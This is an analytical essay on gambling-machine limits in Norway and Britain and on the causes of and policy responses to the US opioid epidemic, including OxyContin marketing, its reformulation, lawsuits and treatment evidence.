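In 2006 Norway stopped slot machines from accepting banknotes, a measure Australian governments kept postponing. The Productivity Commission cites a study by Hansen and Rossow of 20,000 students, whose gambling on the machines had been stable from 2004 to 2005. After the change, the proportion of frequent players fell by 26%.

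On 1 July 2007 the government removed the machines altogether. Private operators had run them, and much of the profit had gone to charities. Lund (2009) surveyed adult machine players before and after the removal, and found that they gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems afterwards. She found no sign of an illegal market in machines or of a general move to other games. Calls to the national helpline also fell sharply. This is close to the test the substitution argument needs, because the removal covered a whole country and happened on a known date. However, there was no comparison country, and Lund's results cover only the first months.

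The state gambling company, Norsk Tipping, then introduced its own terminals, which were fewer in number and ran slower games. Players needed a personal card, and at first nobody could lose more than 400 kroner a day or 2,200 a month (roughly US$65 and US$350 at the time). Players could not opt out of these limits, unlike those the Commission proposed.

The improvement may not have lasted. Surveys by the University of Bergen put problem gambling at 0.9% of the population in 2015 and 1.4% in 2019, when foreign gambling websites were easy to reach and advertised heavily. Gamblers may have slowly moved from the banned machines to these websites, or online gambling might have spread anyway, but in either case the ban did not protect Norwegians from it.

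### Britain cuts the stake

British betting shops had terminals that offered roulette and similar games, with stakes of up to £100 every 20 seconds. On 1 April 2019 the government cut the maximum to £2. The industry had argued that problem gamblers use many products and would switch to others. The regulator had recommended a limit of £30 or lower on roulette, and ministers chose the strict end of that range.

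The hourly sums show why the cut mattered, but it did not affect the slots on the same terminals, which already had a £2 limit. Slots keep a larger share of stakes than roulette, which keeps only 2.7%, and they run much faster. The table assumes that slots in shops return 90% of stakes and online slots 95%.

| Game | Maximum stake | Spins per hour | Average hourly loss at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
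| Shop roulette before April 2019 | £100 | 180 | £486 |
| Shop roulette after April 2019 | £2 | 180 | £10 |
| Shop slots | £2 | 1,440 | £288 |
| Online slots from April 2025, age 25 and over | £5 | 1,440 | £360 |
| Online slots from May 2025, age 18 to 24 | £2 | 1,440 | £144 |

Revenue from roulette on the terminals collapsed. Some players moved to the slots, but this offset far less than the full loss, and betting shops' total machine revenue fell by hundreds of millions of pounds in the first year. William Hill announced that it would close about 700 shops. Nobody has a good estimate of how much money moved online, or of the effect on problem gambling, because the pandemic closed the shops within a year and the official survey later changed its methods.

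Online slots had no legal stake limit until April 2025, when the government set one of £5. A £2 limit for adults under 25 followed in May. Revenue from online slots was still higher in April to June 2025 than a year earlier, so the limits evidently did not hurt the industry much. Most players were probably betting below them already. The increase does not show that the limits failed, because revenue had been growing for years.

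### What the treasury stands to lose

Gambling taxes supply about 10% of the revenue that Australia's states and territories raise themselves. Suppose machines account for 60% of this, and a binding card reduced machine revenue by 20%. The state would lose 1.2% of its own tax revenue (10% × 60% × 20%). It could make up the loss elsewhere, but the loss would appear in the next budget, while the benefits would go mainly to families. The Productivity Commission estimated the social cost of problem gambling at $4.7 billion a year or more, most of which treasurers don't have to include in their accounts.

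This probably helps explain why states prefer exclusion registers and counselling to loss limits. It does not explain why the federal government gave way in 2012, because the states collect the machine taxes. For the federal government, fear of losing seats was enough reason to give way. Norway's government has a more direct financial interest than the states, since it owns the company that runs the terminals, yet it imposed the strictest limits of all.

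In its October 2018 budget, Britain's Treasury scheduled the £2 limit for a year later, and the gambling minister, Tracey Crouch, resigned over the delay. The government then brought the limit forward to April 2019. On the day it took effect, the tax on online casino games rose from 15% to 21% to cover the expected shortfall in tax revenue. The replacement revenue came largely from online slots.

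## How much of the opioid epidemic the drugs explain

Researchers have much better data on opioids than on gambling machines, because American death certificates record overdoses and usually name the kind of drug. Ruhm (2018) reports in *Drivers of the Fatal Drug Epidemic* that annual overdose deaths rose from 16,849 in 1999 to 63,632 in 2016. Economists disagree about why so many more Americans were taking dangerous drugs, and about how many would have died even if the drugs had stayed scarce.

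### Despair and the drug environment

The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton coined the term "deaths of despair" for deaths from suicide, alcoholic liver disease and drug overdose. In *Deaths of despair redux* (2018), they explain that they chose the term as a label but also proposed a cause. They regard all three as suicides in a very broad sense, and attribute them to a long deterioration in the lives of Americans without a college degree who became adults after 1970. This deterioration involves wages, worse jobs, fewer marriages, weaker unions, changing religious practices, and parents who live apart from children they barely know. On this account, opioids "added fuel to an already bad situation".

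The economist Christopher Ruhm attributes the epidemic mainly to what he calls the drug environment, meaning the availability, price and riskiness of drugs. Doctors prescribed far more opioids after 1996, heroin became purer and cheaper, and illegal fentanyl spread from about 2013. On his account, deaths could have risen sharply even if people's lives had not got worse.

These positions overlap, since Case and Deaton accept that cheap and plentiful drugs are an important immediate cause. The main disagreement is over how many people would have died if the supply of drugs had not changed. Ruhm's hypothesis is wider than the product framing because it covers careless doctors and heroin traffickers as well as Purdue Pharma, so evidence that supply drove the epidemic is not necessarily evidence against one company.

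### Ruhm's comparison of counties

Ruhm compared 3,098 counties. For each, he calculated how much the drug death rate changed between 1999 and 2015, and how five economic measures changed over roughly the same years: unemployment, poverty, household income, house prices and competition from Chinese imports.

Counties with worsening economies had larger rises in deaths. Using the five measures alone, Ruhm estimated that economic change explained 33% of the rise. When he controlled for differences between counties in age, sex and racial make-up, education, share of immigrants, medical services and drug laws, the figure fell to between 5% and 9%.

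The range reflects the difficulty of controlling for population changes. A failing economy can change who lives in a county, for example by driving young people away, so these controls may hide some of the economy's effect. The 5% estimate has this problem. For the 9% estimate, Ruhm replaced each county's actual population changes with ones predicted from trends across its wider region. He also calculated that modest confounding from unmeasured factors would reduce the economic effect to zero.

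Ruhm's percentages measure how closely economic decline and the rise in deaths went together across counties, not how much of the national rise economic decline caused. Ruhm took the rise in deaths associated with a one-standard-deviation worsening of the economy and divided it by the standard deviation of the rise in deaths. A standard deviation measures how much counties typically differ from the average.

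The appendix to an earlier version, Ruhm's *Deaths of Despair or Drug Problems?* (2018), allows a rough conversion. Deaths rose by an average of 10.37 per 100,000. The 9% estimate corresponds to 0.79 extra deaths per 100,000 for each standard deviation of economic worsening. In the average county, unemployment worsened by about 1.7 standard deviations and income by only 0.5, while house prices improved. Even if the whole economy had worsened as much as unemployment did, it would account for only a small share of the national rise, about 13% (0.79 × 1.7 ÷ 10.37), though the exact figure is uncertain.

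Case and Deaton replied that Ruhm had rejected a claim they never made. They had already shown that deaths of despair kept rising through the Great Recession, and that mortality in European countries did not differ in line with how different their recessions were. Their explanation goes back decades before 1999 and involves much more than income.

They are right that a comparison of economic changes after 1999 cannot measure damage that began in the 1970s. If the decline affected working-class people in every county, a comparison between counties could miss its effect, much as Geoffrey Rose's imagined study of a country where everyone smokes would miss the effect of smoking. But this also makes the broader claim harder to test, and a slow decline does not by itself explain why overdose deaths rose so much faster than deaths from alcohol or suicide. By Ruhm's figures, the drug death rate rose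 by 170% from 1999 to 2015, compared with about 50% for alcohol deaths and 30% for suicides by other means.

Case and Deaton dispute that count too, because Ruhm classed drug suicides as overdoses and left out a large category of liver deaths that they link to alcohol. Ruhm found that changing these definitions made little difference to his estimates. But suicide rates among white Americans aged 25 to 64 rose in every state over the period, so opioids were not the only problem.

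Ruhm's other test looked at who died. Men and younger adults are more likely than other people to use illegal drugs, so if supply matters, their share of deaths should have risen once heroin and fentanyl replaced pills. The male share of overdose deaths fell by about five percentage points between 1999 and 2010, then rose by about three. The share of deaths among people aged 20 to 39 started at 41%, fell by about half a point a year until 2010, and then rose by almost a point a year. Despair is very unlikely to have shifted from middle-aged women to young men so abruptly, so this is good evidence that supply affects which people die, although those people may still have been in despair.

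### The triplicate states

A more convincing test compares places that received different amounts of a drug for reasons unrelated to how their residents were doing. In *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021) found such a natural experiment in Purdue documents that courts had unsealed.

When Purdue launched OxyContin in 1996, five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) made doctors write prescriptions for strong opioids on triplicate forms. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacist kept another, and the third went to a state agency that looked for irregularities. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. Purdue's market researchers found in 1995 that few doctors in these states would use OxyContin, and recommended promoting it only in other states.

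By 2000, the other states received more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person as the triplicate states. The distribution of hydrocodone, a similar painkiller that the forms did not cover, was nearly identical in both groups, so doctors in the triplicate states were not simply more reluctant to treat pain.

The triplicate states had higher overdose death rates than the other states before 1996, but lower rates within a few years. The table gives the extra deaths that Alpert and colleagues estimate for the other 45 states and Washington, DC, and the death rate their estimates imply if those places had also used triplicate forms in 1996.

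| Period | Extra overdose deaths a year, per 100,000 people | Implied death rate with triplicate forms | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 76% |

If the nontriplicate states had been triplicate states at the launch, they would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths over the whole period, and 45% fewer opioid overdose deaths.

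The estimates depend on the parallel trends assumption, which is that without OxyContin, death rates would have risen by the same amount in both groups. Nobody can observe that directly, but Alpert and colleagues checked it in several ways. The two groups had followed similar trends since 1983. No other combination of five states had such low growth in deaths in all three later periods. The gap also appeared when they compared only counties in large metropolitan areas, and when they controlled for unemployment and for other drug policies.

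Suicides and alcohol deaths showed no comparable change in trend after 1996. They also did not fall in the places where overdoses rose faster, as they should have if OxyContin had only changed how desperate people died. This is evidence against that assumption, which a purely structural explanation relies on.

Alpert and colleagues conclude that differences in marketing, rather than lasting caution among doctors who had used the forms, explain why overdose deaths grew more slowly in the five triplicate states. Indiana and Michigan had dropped their triplicate forms in 1994, only two years before OxyContin's launch, and their overdose deaths then rose almost exactly as in states that had never used them. The five triplicate states had all abandoned the forms by 2004, yet their deaths kept growing slowly. Purdue sent its sales staff mainly to doctors who already prescribed the most opioids,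 so states that it neglected at first continued to get less attention.

This step is less secure than the rest. The study had no state-by-state figures for Purdue's early marketing. The nearest substitute was a record of payments to doctors from 2013 to 2016, when OxyContin payments per person were 44% to 71% higher in non-triplicate states. With only five triplicate states, one unrelated regional trend could also distort the comparison.

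Kaestner (2023), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis Reexamined*, goes further and calls the evidence "largely uninformative" about OxyContin's role. Kaestner thinks the drug accounts for some of the deaths, but only as part of a broad increase in all prescription opioids from 1991 to 2012. That would weaken the case against Purdue but leave the case against prescription opioids in general mostly unchanged.

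Alpert and colleagues' most quoted estimate is that OxyContin explains 79% of the rise in the national overdose death rate since 1996. Their 34% figure is instead a share of deaths. If a death rate climbs from 4 to 12 and a drug is responsible for 4 of the 12, the drug explains a third of the deaths and half of the rise. The 79% is also their least certain estimate, because they had to extrapolate from states with less OxyContin to a country with none. The implied death rate in the table more than doubles even with triplicate forms. Some of that increase may come from the OxyContin that reached triplicate states anyway, and some must have other causes.

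### Did demand grow enough?

Another approach is to test whether people's reasons for wanting opioids became common enough to explain the epidemic. Cutler and Glaeser (2021), in *When Innovation Goes Wrong*, did this for pain, depression, despair and isolation. The increase to explain was large, with legal shipments growing from about three days' typical use per American adult in 1997 to about 20 days' in 2011.

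In surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly, someone in extreme pain was 15 percentage points more likely to start using opioids heavily than someone in no pain, and someone who always felt downhearted was 5 points more likely than someone who never did. These are large effects on individuals, but they explain little of the trend, because pain and low mood did not become much more common. If the share of people in extreme pain rose from 20% to 23%, heavy use would rise by only 3% of 15 points, or 0.45 points.

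Cutler and Glaeser found that pain explained 4% of the growth in heavy opioid use when they counted people whose pain interfered with work, and 20% when they counted people with a painful condition. In a different survey, pain, negative mood, despair and economic insecurity together predicted about a quarter of the growth in prescription painkiller use. Most of the growth came from doctors writing more prescriptions for people who reported the same amount of pain as earlier patients.

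The method is biased towards supply. If easier access to pills made unhappy people more likely to take opioids, despair and supply produced those cases jointly, but the calculation counts only the increase in unhappiness as the contribution of despair. Cutler also disclosed that he was an expert witness for counties suing opioid companies. His conclusion nevertheless agrees with Ruhm's, which came from different data and a different method.

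### Plant closures and the structural case

Job losses can still increase overdoses, and the best evidence comes from the car industry. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality in the United States* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2020) covers 112 manufacturing counties from 1999 to 2016. Of these, 29 had an assembly plant close in their local labour market. Five years after a closure, those counties had 8.6 more opioid deaths per 100,000 people than expected from the trend in the other 83, an increase of about 85%. White men aged 18 to 34 had the largest increase, at 20.1 per 100,000.

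As in Hamilton and colleagues' study of laid-off car workers, the harm is very unlikely to have caused the closures. The result is compatible with Ruhm's, because a closure is a sudden and severe blow to a few places, while he estimated the average effect of mostly milder changes everywhere. Hard times were also less deadly when opioids were scarcer. American factories had been closing for years by 1990, when the national overdose death rate was still below 5 per 100,000.

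Other research suggests that economic decline has a real but limited effect on opioid deaths. *Macroeconomic Conditions and Opioid Abuse* (Hollingsworth, Ruhm and Simon, 2017) found that when a county's unemployment rate rises by one percentage point, its opioid death rate rises by 3.6%. At that rate, unemployment would have to rise by about 20 points to double the deaths. Cutler and Glaeser report a study by Pierce and Schott in which counties more exposed to Chinese imports had two or three more overdose deaths per 100,000 than less exposed ones, a difference of less than a fifth of the national rise. Cutler and Glaeser also found no relationship between the decline of manufacturing and opioid deaths when they repeated an analysis by Charles and colleagues for smaller areas and controlled for age and income. Charles and colleagues had used state data and estimated that the decline could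 explain virtually all of the increase in deaths.

Dasgupta and colleagues offer a different argument for looking beyond prescriptions. The number of opioid prescriptions fell by 13% between 2012 and 2015, yet the overdose death rate rose by 38%. They also cite interviews in a former steelmaking area of Pennsylvania, where people who used heroin blamed hardship, isolation and hopelessness, and called for jobs.

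The interviews are a reason to take despair seriously as a cause, though people are not always good judges of what caused their addiction. The fall in prescriptions shows that cutting off pills does not quickly save people who already depend on opioids. The fall is weaker evidence about the role of economic decline, because the illegal supply of heroin and fentanyl grew in the same years.

### Why deaths rose, and where they rose most

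Drug supply was probably the main reason deaths rose nationally. Ruhm's county data, the triplicate states and the survey data all support this, and they have different weaknesses. Ruhm also calculated that growth in the volume of prescription opioids predicted a rise of 3.17 deaths per 100,000 from those drugs between 2000 and 2011, and the actual rise was 3.70. The share due to OxyContin and its marketing is less certain, and the 79% figure is too fragile to settle it.

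Local demand had more influence on where the deaths occurred. Cutler and Glaeser found that as national shipments grew, an area received 23% more opioids than average if its share of workers on disability insurance in 1990 was one standard deviation higher. It received 38% more if the share of people who reported poor mental health every day of the month was higher by the same measure. General dissatisfaction with life made no clear difference. *The Contributions of Socioeconomic and Opioid Supply Factors to Geographic Variation* identifies economic distress as a key indicator of overdose deaths in rural areas, and exposure to opioids as the key one in cities. But in 2014, New Hampshire and Massachusetts had the highest and fourth-highest opioid death rates of any state despite their healthy economies.

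Researchers can separate the influence of a place from that of its residents by studying people who move. Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams studied disability insurance recipients covered by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. Munnell summarizes their result in *What’s Causing the Epidemic in Drug-Related Deaths among Whites?*, reporting that those who moved to a county with a 20% higher rate of opioid abuse increased their own rate by 6%, starting immediately. Place therefore explained about 30% of the gap between counties.

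The 30% linked to place may reflect more than supply, because a new county brings a different economy and culture as well as different doctors. Alpert and colleagues note that the study could not separate these effects. The other 70% moves with the person and may include opioid dependence that began with a doctor in the old county, so it does not measure despair alone. The result also concerns differences between places, so it cannot show why abuse grew in most of them at once.

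Even if despair caused little of the rise in deaths, reducing despair might prevent many of them, since some required both despair and a dangerous drug. Ruhm expects measures aimed directly at drugs to bring the most immediate benefits, which seems right, but his estimates do not rule out benefits from providing jobs or clinics.

### Heroin and fentanyl

The evidence that supply drove the epidemic remains strong after 2010, but the link to prescription pills becomes less direct. Until then, the triplicate states differed from the others mainly in deaths from the class of drugs that includes OxyContin. After Purdue made the tablets harder to crush in 2010, heroin deaths grew faster in the states that had received more OxyContin, although the difference was not statistically significant. From 2014, a sharp gap opened in deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs. Alpert and colleagues infer that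 early marketing left people dependent on opioids, and that these people later switched to illegal ones.

Geography may account for part of the fentanyl gap. Cutler and Glaeser point out that fentanyl mixes more easily with powdered heroin, which dealers mostly sold east of the Mississippi, than with the black tar heroin common in the west. California, Texas and Idaho are all west of the river. Alpert and colleagues found similar results when they allowed each broad region its own trend, which partly answers this objection.

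The geography of opioid deaths had also changed considerably by the late 2010s. The correlation between an area's opioid death rate in 2008–2010 and its rate in 2016–2018 was 0.45, so the earlier rates account statistically for only about a fifth of the later variation (0.45² ≈ 0.20). Dasgupta and colleagues add that people entering treatment had become more likely to say they started with heroin than with any particular prescription painkiller. OxyContin's marketing could have affected those who started with heroin only indirectly, for example by enlarging the heroin market.

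Overdose deaths have fallen since peaking in August 2023, according to a Northwestern University study that DB Recovery Resources describes in *US drug overdoses*. Half a century of working-class decline is unlikely to have reversed so suddenly, so changes in the drugs, better treatment, or fewer people still at risk are more plausible explanations.

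## What was done about opioids, and what followed

Companies, regulators and courts had been trying remedies for more than twenty years by the time overdose deaths began to fall in 2023. Early on, Purdue blamed people who misused its drug.

### Purdue and the "abusers"

In May 2007 The Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead. Three executives pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. The company admitted that staff had falsely marketed the drug as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers, according to *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty to Misbranding* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia, 2007). Sales staff used graphs that exaggerated how steady the drug's level stayed in a patient's blood. Supervisors trained them to say that abusers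 would struggle to extract the oxycodone for injection, although Purdue's own study had recovered about 68% of it from a tablet by simple means.

Purdue's leaders privately used a harsh version of the user framing. "We have to hammer on the abusers in every way possible," Richard Sackler, a member of the family that owned the company, wrote in a 2001 email quoted in a complaint by the Massachusetts Attorney General. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Unsealed Opioid Complaint* (2019) quotes another of his emails from that year: "Abusers aren't victims; they are the victimizers." Both attorneys general were suing Purdue and had a strong incentive to quote the most damaging lines. But Purdue gave doctors a politer version of the same idea. One of its pamphlets stated that addiction "is not caused by drugs" and that exposure triggers it in susceptible people, most commonly through abuse.

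There was some truth in the user framing. *Opioids and Chronic Pain* blames "pill mills", clinics that handed out opioids with little medical supervision. It also cites a 2007 study of 27,816 people entering addiction treatment, in which 78% of those who had used OxyContin said that nobody had prescribed it to them for a medical reason. Many of the people harmed were therefore not patients following instructions, but Purdue had sold the drug partly on the claim that it would not attract such people. The user framing also helped sales, because a doctor who believed that only untrustworthy people became addicted could feel safe prescribing to everyone else.

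The company and the executives agreed to pay $634.5 million. Prosecutors listed payments that included $276.1 million forfeited to the federal government, $130 million for private claims and $20 million for Virginia's prescription database. None of the listed payments was specifically for treatment. OxyContin's annual sales had passed $3 billion by 2010, so the penalty equaled about eleven weeks of sales at that rate.

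A separate court judgment in 2007 required Purdue to investigate signs that doctors were prescribing improperly. Massachusetts alleges that the company received 572 reports of concern in the second quarter of that year and completed 21 field inquiries. Purdue pleaded guilty to federal felonies again in 2020. Prosecutors said it had lied to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) about its efforts to stop diversion and had paid kickbacks to prescribers.

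Purdue's public defence had changed by then. WJCT's *Massachusetts Attorney General Implicates Family Behind Purdue Pharma In Opioid Deaths* reports that the company accused Massachusetts of vilifying it, though it accounted for under 2% of opioid pain prescriptions, instead of solving "a complex public health crisis". Purdue added that heroin and fentanyl were the leading causes of overdose deaths in the state. The 2% figure counts prescriptions, which understates Purdue's share of the total quantity of the drug. An OxyContin tablet held 10 to 80 milligrams of oxycodone, compared with 2.5 to 10 in Percocet, a common rival. And if pills led people to heroin, heroin deaths do not show that Purdue was blameless.

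### A pill that was hard to crush

A whole OxyContin tablet released its oxycodone over 12 hours, but anyone who crushed it got the full dose at once. In April 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a version that turned gummy when crushed and was much harder to snort or inject. Purdue stopped shipping the old tablets on 5 August, without public notice, and began shipping only the new ones on 9 August (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018, *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*). It told the FDA on 10 August (FDA, 2013). The price did not change, and patients who swallowed the tablets whole got the same relief.

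This remedy followed directly from the product framing, and it reduced misuse of OxyContin. Self-reported misuse fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, although people could still swallow too many tablets and some found ways around the new design. But over the same four years, the heroin death rate, which had been fairly stable for a decade, rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states to test whether the reformulated OxyContin pill caused the rise in heroin deaths. If it did, heroin deaths should have risen most where people had misused OxyContin most. Misuse before the change ranged from 0.26% of teenagers and adults in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island, according to NBER's *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation* (2020). States with high and low misuse had nearly identical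 levels and trends in heroin deaths before 2010, but diverged the following year.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula estimated that each percentage-point fall in misuse brought 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. If misuse fell by 40% in both states, that implies about 1.4 extra deaths per 100,000 in Rhode Island (1.15 × 0.4 × 3.1) and 0.3 in Illinois. Extended to the whole country, their estimates imply that the new pill caused as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths from 2010 to 2013. That national figure is less certain than the comparison between states it is based on. The comparison held up when they left out Florida, which was closing its pill mills at the time, and misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths.

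Evans and colleagues tested every month from the start of 2009 to the end of 2011 as a possible turning point and chose the one when the trend changed most clearly. This was August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions and September 2010 for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids that the DEA tracks showed a significant downturn in that quarter, so a general change in prescribing is an unlikely explanation.

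Both teams concluded that the new pill did not reduce total overdose deaths in the short run, because additional heroin deaths offset the lives saved. That would be substitution of about 100%, far more than researchers found when countries banned pesticides or changed their household gas. But Evans and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their summary of it. They could not detect a fall in combined deaths, but that does not show there was none. When they split the states into four groups, combined deaths grew more slowly after the pill changed in three groups and slightly faster in the fourth, which had both heavy oxycodone use and an established heroin market.

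Alpert, Powell and Pacula cite a survey of 153 people who had misused OxyContin. In it, 33% replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of those chose heroin, or about 23% of the whole sample. Only 3% said they stopped abusing drugs. Street heroin varies in strength and may contain other drugs, so even if only a minority switched to it, enough of them could die to offset the benefit to everyone else.

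The longer-term results look worse. Powell and Pacula later followed deaths to 2017. According to the NBER summary, overdose deaths rose more in states with more initial misuse, as did fentanyl deaths from about 2013. Powell and Pacula suspect that the new pill enlarged local markets for illegal drugs, which then harmed people who had never taken OxyContin.

### Other pills and the dispute over heroin

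Some researchers think these studies identify the wrong event as the cause. Zhang and Guth, in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, used detailed sales records and concluded that people moved mainly to generic oxycodone and that the reformulation had no overall effect on heroin deaths. Graham, de New and colleagues, in *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, found that some users first moved to Opana ER, a similar painkiller. More users then turned to heroin after Opana ER's manufacturer reformulated it too, 18 months after the OxyContin change.

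Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, studied only West Virginia, where most of the opioid tablets delivered from 2006 to 2014 were generic oxycodone or hydrocodone. Shipments of all these tablets peaked in the third quarter of 2011. A model in which illegal opioids' share of overdose deaths began to climb after that peak fitted the data better than one based on the new OxyContin. But when they measured shipments by total strength instead of number of tablets, the peak moved to late 2012 and the model fitted worse than the OxyContin one.

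The new pill probably pushed many people towards heroin, given how closely the timing and geography match, but 80% is best read as an upper estimate. The critics' alternative explanation, that shrinking shipments of all pills drove people to heroin, also concerns supply, so the lesson for anyone restricting a drug would be much the same.

### Patents as a motive

Purdue's main patent on the original tablet was due to expire on 16 April 2013. That day, the FDA announced that Purdue had withdrawn the tablet for safety or effectiveness reasons, and that the agency would therefore accept no generic copies (Karst, 2013, *“Opioid Spring” Blossoms*). The FDA reasoned that the old and new versions relieved pain equally well, but the old one was easier to abuse, so its benefits no longer outweighed its risks. The same day, the FDA let Purdue describe the new tablet's abuse-deterrent properties on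 its label.

In *Purdue Pharma & OxyContin*, the law scholars Rooksby and Sherkow debated whether this was a safety measure or a trick. Sherkow pointed out that Purdue had asked the FDA to declare unsafe a pill that it had sold since the 1990s. He argued that if safety had been the aim, Purdue would not have waited until its patent had almost run out. He would have let generic copies of the old pill compete and had doctors specify the new one for patients they worried about. Rooksby, who had once defended Purdue in a patent case, replied that the company applied for patents on tamper-resistant designs in 2001 and 2003. It then spent years and $100 million on a version that relieved pain as well as the old one.

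The early patent applications suggest that Purdue had a real interest in a safer pill, and the new patents, which would last until at least 2025, also gave it a strong reason to finish developing one. Endo, which made Opana ER, also asked the FDA to rule its own old tablet unsafe, and sued to speed up the decision. The FDA refused in 2013. In 2017 it asked Endo to withdraw the new version, because people had switched from snorting Opana to injecting it and some had caught HIV from shared needles.

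The patents may also explain why Purdue adopted this remedy willingly while it resisted others, such as selling less of the drug.

### Databases, dose limits and pain patients

Governments meanwhile tried to reduce the number of pills. Almost every state built a prescription monitoring programme, a database that shows doctors whether a patient already gets opioids elsewhere. This approach draws on the user framing because it is used to find patients who "shop" for doctors, but it can also expose doctors who prescribe recklessly. Buchmueller and Carey (2018) found that these databases had little effect on Medicare patients unless the law required doctors to consult them. Where it did, the share of patients who got opioids from five or more doctors fell by about 8%.

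Evidence on deaths is weaker. Fink and colleagues (2018) reviewed 17 studies and found low-strength evidence that monitoring reduced fatal overdoses. Three of the six studies that examined heroin overdoses found an increase.

In 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to avoid or carefully justify daily opioid doses equivalent to 90 milligrams or more of morphine. The advice was voluntary and aimed at primary care, but insurers, pharmacies and state legislatures turned its numbers into firm limits.

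Prescribing was already declining. The American Action Forum, a think tank, calculates that the amount prescribed per person fell from the equivalent of 782 milligrams of morphine in 2010 to 599 in 2016. Growth in deaths involving prescription opioids slowed from 13.4% a year before 2010 to 4.8% a year afterwards. Lower prescribing may have contributed to that slowdown, although heroin and fentanyl kept total opioid deaths rising.

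Some of the harm fell on people already taking high doses for pain. Dasgupta and colleagues describe doctors who "fired" patients they suspected of seeking drugs, when those patients needed more care. Agnoli and colleagues (2021) studied 113,618 patients who had been on stable, fairly high doses. After doctors began to reduce the dose, patients had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal crises per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 among patients without a reduction. Doctors may have cut doses for patients who were already doing badly, so the reductions may not have caused the whole difference.

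In *When Supply Falls, Demand Moves*, Webster makes the structural case against these limits, arguing that suffering "migrated into more dangerous markets" when doctors prescribed less. He adds that a high dose in an insurance record may reflect severe pain rather than addiction. His argument is strong for long-term patients but weaker for people who have never taken an opioid, since they cannot become dependent through a prescription they never receive.

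The CDC later accepted part of this criticism. In its 2022 guideline, it dropped the dose thresholds from its formal recommendations, told doctors not to stop long-term patients' opioids abruptly, and warned legislators and insurers against treating the advice as a rigid standard.

### Nuisance suits and the settlements

Thousands of state and local governments sued the companies that made, distributed and dispensed opioids. Most sued for public nuisance, which did not require them to link each death to a particular pill.

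The theory did badly in the highest courts that considered it. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million in 2019, but the state's supreme court overturned the award in 2021. In Ohio, a federal judge ordered the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart to pay two counties $650 million. The Ohio Supreme Court ruled in December 2024 that the state's product liability statute barred such claims, which meant in effect that a complaint about the sale of a product had to meet the requirements of product law.

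But most of the large companies had already settled by then, since none could be sure how the courts would rule. Three distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, and Johnson & Johnson up to $5 billion. The three pharmacy chains agreed to pay nearly $14 billion. Including settlements by other manufacturers, the total exceeds $50 billion.

The $50 billion in settlements, spread over 18 years, is about $8 a year for each American. The Massachusetts complaint cites a White House estimate that each opioid death costs society $9.6 million. At that rate, the settlements would cover the cost of about 5,200 deaths.

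Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Its first plan would have protected the Sacklers from further lawsuits even though they had not filed for bankruptcy themselves, and the Supreme Court rejected it 5–4 in June 2024. In November 2025, a judge approved a replacement worth about $7.4 billion, under which the family pays up to $6.5 billion over 15 years. People and governments that refuse the deal can still sue them. The plan also ends the family's ownership and passes the business to a new company, Knoa Pharma.

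States had spent most of their tobacco settlement money on things other than smoking, so the lawyers who drafted the main opioid agreements required governments to spend at least 85% of the money on dealing with opioids. The permitted uses are broad and include treatment, naloxone, prevention and some police programmes. State and local governments received more than $6 billion in 2022 and 2023 and had spent or committed only about a third of it by the end of 2023, according to records gathered by KFF Health News and its partners. Several hundred million dollars of that went to treatment. Saving some of the money is sensible because payments last 18 years, but some people who need treatment now may die before a county spends what it has saved.

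### Treatment and naloxone

Methadone and buprenorphine are themselves opioids. They act slowly enough to prevent withdrawal and craving without much of a high, so a patient can hold a job and stop buying drugs of unknown strength. Sordo and colleagues (2017) combined studies that followed patients during and after treatment.

| Medicine | Overdose deaths per 1,000 person-years in treatment | After leaving treatment |
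|---|---|---|
| Methadone | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| Buprenorphine | 1.4 | 4.6 |

People who stay in treatment may be more stable to begin with, so the medicines probably do not account for the whole gap. Even half of that gap would be a large effect, and few other measures against opioid deaths have evidence this good.

Yet only about a quarter of American adults who needed treatment for opioid addiction received one of the recommended medicines in 2022. Patients generally have to collect methadone from special clinics, often every day at first. Dasgupta and colleagues noted in 2018 that West Virginia and Kentucky, two of the worst-affected states, did not let Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor people, cover long-term methadone treatment. Doctors needed a federal waiver to prescribe buprenorphine until Congress abolished the requirement in December 2022. Buprenorphine prescriptions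 barely rose afterwards, which suggests that stigma, low payment and a shortage of willing doctors mattered more than the waiver.

Naloxone reverses an overdose by pushing opioids off the receptors in the brain that control breathing. Walley and colleagues (2013) compared overdose death rates in Massachusetts communities with and without programmes that trained drug users and their families to give it. Rates were 27% lower where programmes had trained up to 100 people per 100,000 residents, and 46% lower where they had trained more. In 2023, the FDA allowed shops to sell a naloxone nasal spray without a prescription. Somebody else must be present to give naloxone, and it does not reduce the person's dependence on opioids.

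### Why deaths fell after 2023

About 105,000 Americans died of drug overdoses in 2023 and about 80,000 in 2024. The CDC's provisional count for the 12 months ending in August 2025 was about 73,000.

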